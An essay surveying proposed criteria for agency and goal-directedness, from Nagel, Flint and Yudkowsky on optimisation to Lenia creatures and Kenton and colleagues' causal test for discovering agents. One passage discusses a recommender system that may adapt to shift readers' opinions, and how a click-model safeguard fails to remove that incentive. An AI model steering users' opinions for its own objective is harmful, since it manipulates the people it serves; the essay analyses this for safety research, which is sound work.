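The double pendulum was the easier of our two pendulums for this criterion, because it has no actions. The other is a single pendulum that receives random blows, with enough friction to keep its motion steady on average, and it meets all three conditions. Each blow comes from the left or the right by a fair coin toss, and we record the blows as $A$. The pendulum's state doesn't determine the next blow, so it has one bit of choice. The blows have an effect if they are strong enough to show up in the next reading. The asymmetry is −1 bit, nearly twice the size of HalfCheetah's.

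Replacing it with a counter on a ring of eight squares can give the right $P$ as well. A random draw moves the counter forward zero to seven squares. The state, the draw and the outcome each have 3 bits of entropy, and the state and draw together determine the outcome, so $P$ is $3/9$, exactly one third.

The blows aren't the pendulum's own actions, but the three formulas give us no way to determine that. Hafez and colleagues describe $A$ as the agent's chosen intervention, which assumes that we have already found an agent and know what it chooses. Tsiokos's test case with an outside schedule was meant to expose this mistake. Even if we require the actions to come from inside the system, Dung's robot that selects its movements at random passes, because the choice condition measures only randomness.

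If the chess program always plays the same move in the same position, $H(A\mid S)$ is zero and by this measure it isn't an agent, however well it plays. It becomes one if its programmer makes it choose randomly between equally good moves. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they pick each token. Hafez and colleagues ran their student model at 0.7 and at 0.1, and they cite a temperature above zero as the evidence that it has choice. The same model would fail at temperature zero, even though its abilities would be unchanged.

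It seems wrong to me that a coin toss should make this difference. When we say a chess player had a choice, we mean partly that other moves were open to them and that they would have played differently if they had had a good reason to. A program that searches its legal moves and plays the best one has something of this, even if it always picks the same move in a given position. To detect this from outside, we would have to change the position or the goal and see whether the move changes.

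### A necessary condition from information processing

Kagan and colleagues make a more modest claim with their three classes of system, since they offer membership of Class III only as a necessary condition. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide because very different mechanisms can produce it, so they look at how a system transforms its input. With $x_t$ for the input and $y_t$ for the output, and leaving out noise, the classes are

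$$\text{I: } y_t=\alpha_t x_t,\qquad \text{II: } y_t=T[x_t],\qquad \text{III: } y_t=T_t[x_t],\;\; T_{t+1}=G(T_t,y_t).$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ doesn't depend on the input, but $T$ may depend on past inputs as well as the present one. The rule $G$ determines how the system's output changes $T_t$.

They simulated one system from each class. The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has already received. For Class III, they added slow adjustments to a memristor's gain and baseline to imitate how biological receptors adapt. They called the Class I example a thermostat, but its switch went on and off on a fixed timetable regardless of the input, whereas a real thermostat switches in response to the temperature.

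The researchers first fed each system a regular wave and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced two straight lines, one for each position of the switch. The plain memristor produced a loop, which is a sign of memory, and retraced it on every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop shifted and changed shape from cycle to cycle.

They then swept the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured how strongly each system responded. The thermostat's response stayed constant, the plain memristor's settled to a constant, and the adaptive memristor's rose markedly after about 30 seconds. When the input switched sign, the thermostat's output followed with no delay, the plain memristor's with a small fixed delay, and the adaptive memristor's with a delay that kept growing.

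These tests distinguish the three devices, but the line between Class II and Class III depends on how we describe a system. Kagan and colleagues say that the plain memristor has a fixed rule, even though its resistance keeps changing, because the formula for the change stays the same. The formula by which the adaptive memristor adjusts its gain and baseline also stays the same, so if we count the gain and baseline as part of its internal state, it has a fixed rule too and belongs in Class II. We can redescribe any Class III system this way by treating $T_t$ as a state and $G$ as the rule. We could still separate the classes on the grounds that the gain and baseline change much more slowly than the rest of the device, but the difference would then be one of degree. This dependence on description is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on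 the observer's frame because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system.

If we accept their way of drawing the line, the hierarchy correctly excludes both pendulums, because the laws of their motion don't change with what they do. It also seems to exclude the HalfCheetah runners, whose policies the researchers had frozen, and a chess program that learns nothing from its games. Adding a coin toss to the chess program would make no difference. The hierarchy includes a bacterium, because its receptors become less sensitive after a period of strong stimulation, but it also includes a river, because its flow carves the bed that directs its later flow. Including the river is acceptable for a necessary condition, but we would need another criterion to distinguish it from the bacterium.

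## Convergence on a target despite disturbance

We could not distinguish a bacterium from a river by information processing alone, so we might look instead at where a system ends up. A woodpecker hunting for grubs can reach them from many starting points, and if something drives it off, it comes back. Many twentieth-century philosophers of biology treated this pattern as the mark of a goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

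The philosopher Ernest Nagel called a system plastic with respect to a state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. He called it persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to whatever would otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates both with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the level rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, cites sources for the idea from as early as 1945, but distinguishes the two properties slightly differently. For him, a persistent system stays on course despite a disturbance, while a plastic one changes course to get around it.

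This approach is attractive because it needs only ordinary causes. The kidneys respond to the current state of the blood, so we don't have to suppose that a future state pulls the animal towards it.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, keep Nagel's two marks and add an explanation of how a system comes to have them. On their "field theory", a small thing moves within a larger field that directs it. A dung beetle, for example, leaves the dung pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, by using polarised light in the sky to track its heading. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that no stored list of movements would work as well, because a single stumble could ruin it, while the light is available wherever the beetle goes.

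They accept that a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The rock lacks agency, which on their account requires the guiding field and the thing it guides to be parts of the same system. They contrast a swimmer whom a rip current drags out to sea with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move persistently away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's own wants direct the movement.

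### Optimising systems and bits

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, makes the same idea more exact. An optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. His main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

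Flint says the basin contains every number the computer can store, but the basin for the code he prints is smaller. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles on −1.414, and if we use 100, the guesses grow without limit. The example still works because he also says that every basin has a rim.

A review posted under the essay points out that the clause about disturbances is redundant. If a push leaves the system inside its basin, the system just has a new starting point, so persistence follows from plasticity. Disturbances that change the surroundings are different. A barrier halfway down a valley stops a rolling ball, but a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. For this reason, Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball alone at the weak end and the ball with a robot further up. He adds that the robot introduces new weaknesses,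 since a single wrong bit in its memory may disable it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had proposed a measure that looks at the result instead of the path. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and asks how few of them are at least as good as the one that came about:

$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}.$$

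Suppose the robot on our five-by-five grid prefers to be as near as possible to a charger in one corner. If it ends up at the charger, only one of the 25 cells is at least as good, so it scores $\log_2 25\approx4.64$ bits. If it stops one cell short, three cells are at least as good, so it scores $\log_2(25/3)\approx3.06$ bits. A robot that lands on a random cell scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a low score from one trial is weak evidence about whether the robot is steering toward the charger.

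### The ball, the bottle cap and the Lorenz system

A ball in a bowl is plastic and persistent, and it satisfies Flint's definition, as he says. If the bowl is 32 cm wide and the ball always comes to rest within a circle 1 cm wide, the target takes up 1/1,024 of the area seen from above. If we assume that the ball prefers the bottom, it scores 10 bits, more than twice as many as the robot at its charger.

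Daniel Filan noticed that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle. Yudkowsky's measure is open to this objection. If the room has a thousand times the volume of the bottle, each molecule in the bottle contributes about 10 bits, so a litre of water, which has more than $10^{25}$ molecules, contributes more than $10^{26}$ bits. Flint's definition excludes the cap because its target is no smaller than its basin. Water that starts inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back.

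Flint also excludes billiard balls in motion, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. But some chaotic processes do converge on a target, so a convergence test would not exclude them. A real double pendulum has friction, so however wildly it tumbles, it ends up hanging straight down from almost any starting position, and it returns there if we push it.

One could reply that the pendulum is no longer chaotic by the time it gets there. The Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, rules out this reply. With the standard parameters, its equations are

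$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The volume of a cloud of starting points changes at a relative rate equal to the sum of each variable's effect on its own rate of change, which is $-10-1-\tfrac83\approx-13.67$. The volume therefore shrinks as $V(t)=V(0)\,e^{-13.67t}$, to about one 860,000th of its original size in one unit of time.

Shrinking alone would not stop the cloud from stretching into an endless thread. To rule that out, take the quantity $W=28x^2+10y^2+10(z-56)^2$, which is large far from the centre. From the equations,

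$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-20\left[28x^2+y^2+\tfrac83(z-28)^2-\tfrac83\cdot 28^2\right].$$

The bracket is positive everywhere outside an ellipsoid, so $W$ falls there and every trajectory from outside moves inward. Nearly all trajectories settle onto an attractor that has no volume and is shaped like a pair of wings. If we push the state off the attractor, it quickly returns, usually to a different place. On the attractor, the motion never repeats, and two nearby states soon follow quite different paths.

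So the Lorenz system has a wide basin, a tiny target and a reliable return after disturbance, yet it is chaotic. It passes where the billiard balls fail because we took the whole attractor as the target instead of any one place on it. Flint wonders whether a condition from the theory of differential equations might be relevant, namely that solutions change continuously with their starting points. Adding this condition wouldn't help here, because the Lorenz equations meet it. Over any fixed time, we can keep two solutions as close as we like by starting them close enough together.

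In all these cases, we chose the target by watching where the system went. Any process that ends up in the same place regardless of where it started will pass such a test. As Bedau observes, this method can also misidentify real goals, since a faulty regulator that holds the wrong value would count as aiming at that value.

### More complicated machinery

Nagel knew that a ball in a bowl also returns to the same point after a disturbance, and he looked for an extra condition to exclude it. Bedau examines six versions of this condition and finds that each either admits something like a pendulum, which has no goal, or excludes something that has one.

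Requiring at least two independent variables doesn't exclude a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude the pendulum either, if it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is built, so that it disappears when we take the system apart. A ball in a bowl also meets this condition, because the ball no longer returns to the bottom once the bowl is smashed.

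The last proposal is that the link between disturbance and correction must not be simple or direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose rubber band lengthens and shortens with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. I think this refutes the proposal, because we can make the link as indirect as we like without giving the pendulum a goal.

Babcock and McShea avoid the problem by letting the ball count as goal-directed. Nagel had rejected this because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. They can answer that we can now use agency to make the distinction, but agency then depends heavily on what is inside a system. If we seal a steel ball and a magnet in a box, the field and the ball it guides are both parts of the box. On their view, a system's degree of agency depends on how many such fields it contains and how deeply they are nested,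 so they might have to grant the box a little agency.

### A system far from equilibrium

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A living cell is far from equilibrium because it keeps its state only as long as energy and matter flow through it, whereas a ball at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium and stays there without a supply of energy. On this account, a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of the attractor's basin. Heylighen uses this definition to derive plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and the way many parts act together towards one result.

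The requirement excludes the ball and both pendulums once they have come to rest. It doesn't exclude the fluid Lorenz modelled, which keeps moving only because it is heated from below. Flames and hurricanes also meet the requirement. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) use flames, hurricanes and the thermostat to argue that returning to an attractor is too permissive to be a sufficient condition for agency.

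Requiring a system to be far from equilibrium may also exclude too much. We can't say whether a simulated system is far from equilibrium if the simulation has no variable for energy. For example, the three Lorenz equations would meet the requirement as a description of a heated fluid, but it's unclear whether they would meet it as pure mathematics, even though they converge in exactly the same way.

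### Self-produced constraints

A cell makes the membrane that holds its chemistry together, and the chemistry keeps the membrane in repair, whereas a hurricane doesn't make the warm sea that feeds it. The cell's mutual dependence is called closure of constraints, which Fulda describes as a network of parts that together produce and maintain themselves as a whole. Closure is how a cell can have its own norm, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

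Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, suggest how this could begin without life. A self-organising process tends to undermine itself, but they show that two such processes can be linked so that each limits the other's self-undermining and produces the conditions the other needs. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain more specific goals on the same basis. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor in an organism's sensing and movement, tied through a network of means and ends to the organism's self-maintenance.

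This repair excludes the problem cases of the ball, the pendulums and the Lorenz fluid, but it also excludes machines such as chess programs, however well they pursue their targets. Fulda regards thermostats and guided missiles as purposive but not as agents, because their designers chose their goals. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) similarly class artificial systems with assigned objectives as merely "structural" self-organisation, even when a system works out for itself which features of its input matter.

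Some of the people who require self-production for agency think that it, too, is not enough. López-Díaz and Gershenson count it as autonomy, but say that an agent must also adjust its interactions with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. Fulda argues that a full account of how a cheetah's body maintains itself would not explain why it turns left after a gazelle. We explain the turn by saying that the gazelle went left and that the cheetah would have turned right if the gazelle had. He therefore wants to identify agents by their persistent and plastic behaviour first, and then use closure of constraints to explain how such behaviour is physically possible.

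### An independent preference ordering

We could instead require that the target be chosen independently of the system's past behavior. Suppose we decide in advance that the Lorenz system should keep $x$ positive. Its equations are unchanged if we reverse the signs of $x$ and $y$ together, so a typical trajectory meets this target only half the time, which is no better than chance. When $x$ becomes negative, the system shows no tendency to return to positive values and stay there.

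But the system would easily pass if the target were to stay within 100 units of the origin, just as a rock passes if the target is to stay where it is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If the default includes gravity, the ball's rolling to the bottom of the bowl doesn't count as optimisation. To specify the default, however, we have to know which part of the system is the agent and what it would mean for that part to do nothing.

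Yudkowsky's ordering is supposed to be the agent's own, so we have to find out what the agent prefers. He warns against attributing preferences too readily. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

Bedau looks for the independent standard in value. In his view, the ball in the bowl has no goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines a creature with a ball and a bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The ball moves as before, but its movement now benefits the creature, so the ball has a function within a system that has a goal. This handles the chaotic cases neatly, but we need to know which things can benefit. Bedau says that water is good for a plant but not for a whirlpool in a bath, because a whirlpool has no interests. He admits that explaining this difference would require a theory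 of value, which he does not supply.

### Creatures in Lenia

The shape of attractors can do more than bring a system back to rest. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, using patterns in Lenia, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Some patterns hold their shape as they glide across the grid, and people who work with Lenia call them creatures.

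The researchers blacked out parts of the grid. A cell next to a blacked-out region averages only over its visible neighbours, so if half the usual weight is missing, the other half counts double. They started four creatures at the centre of ten such environments, facing in each of 360 directions, and ran them for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blacked-out regions or follow their edges, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth, S1s, usually died on contact.

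Dead creatures leave no long paths, so a map of long paths would show mostly turns away even if the creatures turned at random. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers placed a hidden patch of three by three cells at every point of each creature's body in turn, then measured how long the creature took to recover, how distorted it became and how far its heading changed. A patch on the right flank generally made it turn left, and vice versa. Creatures made large turns only after long recoveries in which they became badly distorted. The spots where a patch caused a large turn lay next to spots where a patch was fatal or the creature did not recover its form.

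The researchers tested whether a creature had recovered by sorting its cell values by size and comparing the list with that of a typical healthy specimen. They counted it as recovered if the average difference over five steps was no larger than the natural variation in 5,400 snapshots. The test ignores where the values are, so a scrambled creature could pass in principle. However, the researchers report that the test reliably separated creatures from empty grids, runaway growth and changed forms.

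Their explanation is that each creature's attractor fixes its shape but not its heading, so a disturbed creature regains its shape but may end up heading in a different direction. The Lorenz system also returns to a different place on its attractor, but the three Lenia creatures' change of heading tends to take them away from whatever disturbed them. S1s is just as free to change its heading, but its front is so fragile that a patch there usually kills it before it can turn.

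Heylighen's definition excludes these creatures because Lenia has no energy variable, and Cool and colleagues consider that exclusion a mistake. They suggest that a measure based only on the geometry of attractors might put the ball, the creatures and living things on one scale, but they leave open whether such a measure is possible. One obstacle is that nobody can map a whole basin of attraction in a space with so many dimensions, and tests with hidden patches cover only a small part of it. The study also covered only four creatures and one kind of disturbance, and the researchers can't yet predict from a rule whether its creatures will turn away.

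They also acknowledge that the direction of the turn could have been different. Geometry alone would describe a creature that steered into hidden regions just as well as one that avoided them. I would expect the creatures to turn away from a hidden strip even if the only safe part of the grid lay behind it.

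## Adapting behaviour to its consequences

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and his co-authors, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The Lenia creatures would presumably keep turning away from a hidden region even if doing so became fatal, because nothing in the rule that moves them depends on where a turn leads.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

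### The sprinkler and the grass

When Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler, the grass gets greener. An ordinary causal graph shows this as an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass, and it would show the effect of rain in the same way. To represent the fact that Mr Jones waters the lawn because of what watering does, MacDermott and colleagues add a second layer to the graph. The sprinkler and the grass are object-level variables, which take some value on any given day. Each also has a mechanism variable, which specifies how that value comes about. With $S$ for whether the sprinkler is on, $G$ for how green the grass is, and a tilde for each mechanism, this mechanised causal graph has four arrows:

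$$S\to G,\qquad \tilde S\to S,\qquad \tilde G\to G,\qquad \tilde G\to\tilde S.$$

$\tilde S$ is Mr Jones's watering policy, and $\tilde G$ is the way the grass responds to water. The first arrow represents influence and the last represents adaptation. Rain also influences the grass, but it doesn't adapt, since replanting the lawn with a variety that needs less water wouldn't change how much it rains.

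We can intervene on either layer. If we paint the grass green one afternoon, we change $G$ for that day only, too late for Mr Jones to adjust his policy. If we replant the lawn, we change $\tilde G$, and he can adjust his policy once he finds out.

The arrow from $\tilde G$ to $\tilde S$ seems to run backwards, from an effect to its cause. Kenton and his co-authors explain such arrows with a program that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. In Mr Jones's case, this week's policy depends on how the grass looked last week, and that depended on how the grass responds to water. If we draw every week separately, all the arrows point forward in time. If we leave out last week's grass and treat the weeks as repetitions of one situation, a direct arrow from $\tilde G$ to $\tilde S$ remains. An intervention on a mechanism must therefore last through many repetitions, and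 we measure the response after any learning has settled.

### How the discovery procedure works

Kenton and his co-authors show how to find out by experiment which variables are decisions and which are goals. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and each has a mechanism.

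We first look for arrows. For every pair of variables, we hold all the others fixed, change one member of the pair and see whether the other responds. The mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese, as its chances of success explain:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance if it goes right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |
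| The mouse slips three times in four | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| The cheese is on the left nine times in ten | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| The cheese is equally often on either side | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| The mouse slips half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

We then ask why the policy responds. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse's position doesn't affect its chance of getting the cheese, and changes to the ice no longer affect its policy. So the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse must care about it for its own sake. If the mouse slips half the time, its choice doesn't affect its position, and moving the cheese no longer affects its policy. So the policy responded to the cheese because of what the mouse's choice would bring about.

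An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is called terminal. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a utility, which the decision-maker values in itself, and the second is a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and his co-authors prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Roughly, each agent's decisions must affect something it values, and no two agents may share a utility. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention and always break ties the same way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Finally, only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.

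The last assumption matters most for whether adaptation is enough for agency. It excludes anything that adapts its behaviour to the consequences without making a decision, so the theorem can't show that no such thing exists. Kenton and his co-authors acknowledge that the procedure may produce false positives without the stronger assumptions.

The test can also produce false negatives. If the mouse slipped four times in ten instead of one in four, going right would still be best, with a 0.58 chance of cheese, so its policy would stay the same. An unchanged policy is therefore weak evidence against adaptation unless we have tried changes large enough to make another policy better.

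Two further examples in the paper violate the first assumption. The procedure merges a robot and a human into one agent when the robot helps the human and shares the human's goal. It also fails to detect an agent that can get what it wants only by changing how someone else decides. An example might be a parent who wants a tidy room but can only choose how much to pay the child who tidies it.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of its authors estimated that the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow at that rate, but the published procedure may also have to test each pair under every combination of values of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. In response to worries about practicality, the author said the experiment's main value is conceptual, since it clarifies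 our thinking even if we could run it only in principle.

### Two agents in one learning system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and often divides the work between an actor and a critic. In the one-step version that Kenton and his co-authors analyse, the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor chooses an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward $R$. If $Q(A)$ is the critic's estimate for the chosen action $A$, the two components have different utilities:

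$$U_{\text{actor}}=Q(A),\qquad U_{\text{critic}}=-(R-Q(A))^2.$$

So the actor does best by choosing the action with the highest estimate, and the critic does best by estimating accurately.

Suppose the left of two levers opens a box containing a reward of 1 and the right one opens an empty box. The critic's estimates are correct, so the actor pulls the left lever. Now we swap the wires. If we hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps pulling the left lever, because its utility depends only on those estimates. If we hold the actor's rule fixed instead, the critic lowers its estimate for the left lever from 1 to 0. So there is an arrow from the wiring to the critic's rule but none to the actor's. If we fix neither, the actor may change too, but only because the critic has changed.

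The procedure finds two agents here, which helps to avoid a mistake about the system's incentives. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as the only agent. That drawing implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, since neither lies on a path from the critic's estimate to the estimate's accuracy. But the critic and actor together clearly steer towards reward. Treated as one unit, they are a single agent that adapts to how the system is wired.

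The number of agents therefore depends on how finely we describe the system. In the online discussion, the author expected that a coarser description would not change whether there are any agents at all, but had no result to support this. According to the paper itself, the level of detail may affect whether we discover agents.

### Pendulums, kicks and recommendations

We can apply the test to a double pendulum by hanging a small bell near it. Let $X$ be the pendulum's path during the first ten seconds, and let $B$ be whether it then strikes the bell. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is the rule by which gravity and the rods turn a starting position into a path, and the mechanism $\tilde B$ includes the bell's position.

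Changing gravity changes the path, but this is an intervention on $\tilde X$. Adaptation would require an arrow from $\tilde B$ to $\tilde X$, which is absent. If we move the bell, a pendulum released from the same state follows the same path, whether or not that path leads to the bell. The same holds if we replace the bell with any other outcome. Kenton and his co-authors give an abstract example of this kind, in which $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, but no mechanism responds to another. Their procedure finds no agents in it.

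Chaos does make the experiment harder to run. Moving the bell stirs the air slightly, and the pendulum may magnify this until its path is completely different. We might then mistakenly draw an arrow from $\tilde B$ to $\tilde X$, but we wouldn't call the arrow terminal after running the second check, in which we remove the clapper so that the bell stays silent whatever the pendulum does. Moving the bell would still disturb the path, so the pendulum wasn't responding because of what its path would bring about.

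Even if we count the kicks as the randomly kicked pendulum's own actions, it doesn't adapt them to their consequences. The kicks influence where it goes, but a fair coin toss determines them, and the odds stay the same if we move the bell or make the pendulum heavier. Dung's robot that moves at random fails for the same reason. Requiring adaptation therefore has an advantage over empowerment and over Hafez and colleagues' three conditions, which could exclude the kicked pendulum only if we knew beforehand that the kicks weren't its actions.

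The difference between influence and adaptation also matters for systems that people use. A program that recommends articles may shift its readers' opinions, but only as a side effect of what it does, or it could be adapting to that influence. Kenton and his co-authors suggest asking whether the program would recommend different articles if readers' opinions responded differently to its recommendations. They consider a proposed safeguard in which the program aims for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts, instead of actual clicks. If the developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how readers' opinions respond would change the model and then the recommendations, so the program would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

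### The thermostat and its designers

A finished thermostat isn't an agent on this definition, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Kenton and his co-authors say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the frozen policy won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

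It does make the test harder to carry out. We can ask the thermostat's designers what they would have done, and with enough money we can retrain a policy, but we can't rerun human evolution. In the online discussion, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. The same seems to apply to a bacterium. If we reversed the effect of its flagella, we would expect it to swim away from food, because its receptors adjust their sensitivity but not the direction of its drift.

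Including the creation process also makes the criterion very broad. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a thermometer. If we model only the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the thermometer counts as a decision, because its makers would have built it differently for a different temperature scale. By this reasoning, a double pendulum sold as a toy would also qualify, if its manufacturer would have used shorter rods had shorter rods made it livelier.

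| System | Does it influence an outcome? | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if we include what made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock lodged in a pipe by chance | Yes | No | No |
| Double pendulum sold as a toy | Yes | No | Yes, through the manufacturer |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Yes | Usually not | Yes, through training |
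| Bacterium | Yes | Probably not | Yes, through evolution |
| Mr Jones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender could say that the agent in the third row is the thermostat and its designers together. That is true, but it leaves the thermostat itself with no more agency than the toy. The author in the online discussion hoped to separate systems that inherit agency from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

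MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts. They borrow a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. We could then say that a bacterium's swimming adapts over generations and Mr Jones's watering over weeks, which is more informative than a yes or no. This measure doesn't settle how fast a system must adapt for the agency to be its own.

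### Frozen rules and fixed habits

A fixed rule can produce behaviour that adapts. Suppose a robot has to open a door each morning by pressing one of two buttons, and its program tells it to repeat its last choice if that worked and switch if it didn't. If we swap the buttons, the robot changes its choice after one failure. It has adapted if its policy is the button it settles on, but not if its policy is the program, which never changes.

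*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. Kenton and his co-authors never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables. Their procedure finds an agent in the version of the mouse example that has them and none in the version that doesn't. When a commenter raised a similar problem, the author replied that a repeated situation provides a natural division between object-level variables, which vary within one repetition, and mechanisms, which stay the same throughout. On this convention, the robot's choice of button adapts. But another commenter observed that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and then there may be no repetitions to appeal to.

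Some machines clearly adapt to changes in what their actions do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* cites robotic grippers that adjust their policy when one finger becomes less responsive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state, applies corrective steps that a developer chose in advance, whereas a planner works out its steps while running. The paper treats these as points on a continuum.

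A chess program that searches for moves is near the planning end, but it is unclear whether it adapts. If we changed how bishops move, it would keep playing the old game until we updated the rules in its memory, and then it would find good moves for the new one. The definition allows us to inform a system of the change before we test it. We can inform a person just by saying that the rules have changed, but to inform a chess program we have to edit it.

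People can fail the test too. Someone who has watered the lawn every morning for thirty years may keep doing so after we replant it with grass that needs less water, even if we tell them about the change. If they would eventually notice the waterlogged lawn and stop, they adapt slowly. If they would never stop, the watering isn't aimed at the condition of the grass, though it may be aimed at something else, such as half an hour in the garden. A person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences looks similarly rigid, but they do adapt if we count whether the listener hears the truth as an outcome. For example, they would use a different word if the usual one changed its meaning.

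Such replies depend on having the right variables in the model. If the model omits what an agent values, the procedure instead identifies the utility as something that leads to what the agent values. MacDermott and colleagues add that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, although he could still walk around his garden. Kenton et al., in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly say that the procedure works for a given set of variables under certain assumptions. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that we can't call a system adaptive until we have agreed which changes in behaviour count.

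Not every change in behaviour should count as adaptation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proposes measuring how much information flows from an agent's observations to its later choice of policy. By this measure, a robot that switched between two routes whenever it saw a red car would score above zero, although neither route had become better. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires the policy of what it calls a robustly capable agent to be optimal after every change. Hardly any real system could meet that standard. To count as adapting, Mr Jones needs only to change his watering in a direction that suits the new grass.

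### Causes inside the system

Some researchers object that tests of this kind look at a system only from outside. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compared simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks. Each had a "brain" of at most eight on/off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, with selection favouring creatures that caught blocks one unit wide and avoided blocks three units wide. Thirteen populations produced creatures that never made a mistake.

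Six of the thirteen had brains with feedback connections, while in the rest signals ran only forwards. Albantakis compared one brain of each kind using integrated information theory, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. This measure, $\Phi$, is above zero only if every part both affects and is affected by the rest. The two hidden elements with feedback met this condition, and the feedforward brain had a $\Phi$ of zero. Albantakis concludes that only the brain with feedback contains an entity with its own causal boundary, and that we can't infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed.

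The adaptation test would not distinguish these two brains. Both came from the same evolutionary process, which would have produced different brains if the larger blocks had been the food. Considered apart from that process, both have fixed wiring, and presumably neither would cope if we swapped its motors. But Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated brain has goals. Its two elements form at most three mechanisms, enough for distinctions such as "same" and "different", and she leaves open what more a system would need to have goals.

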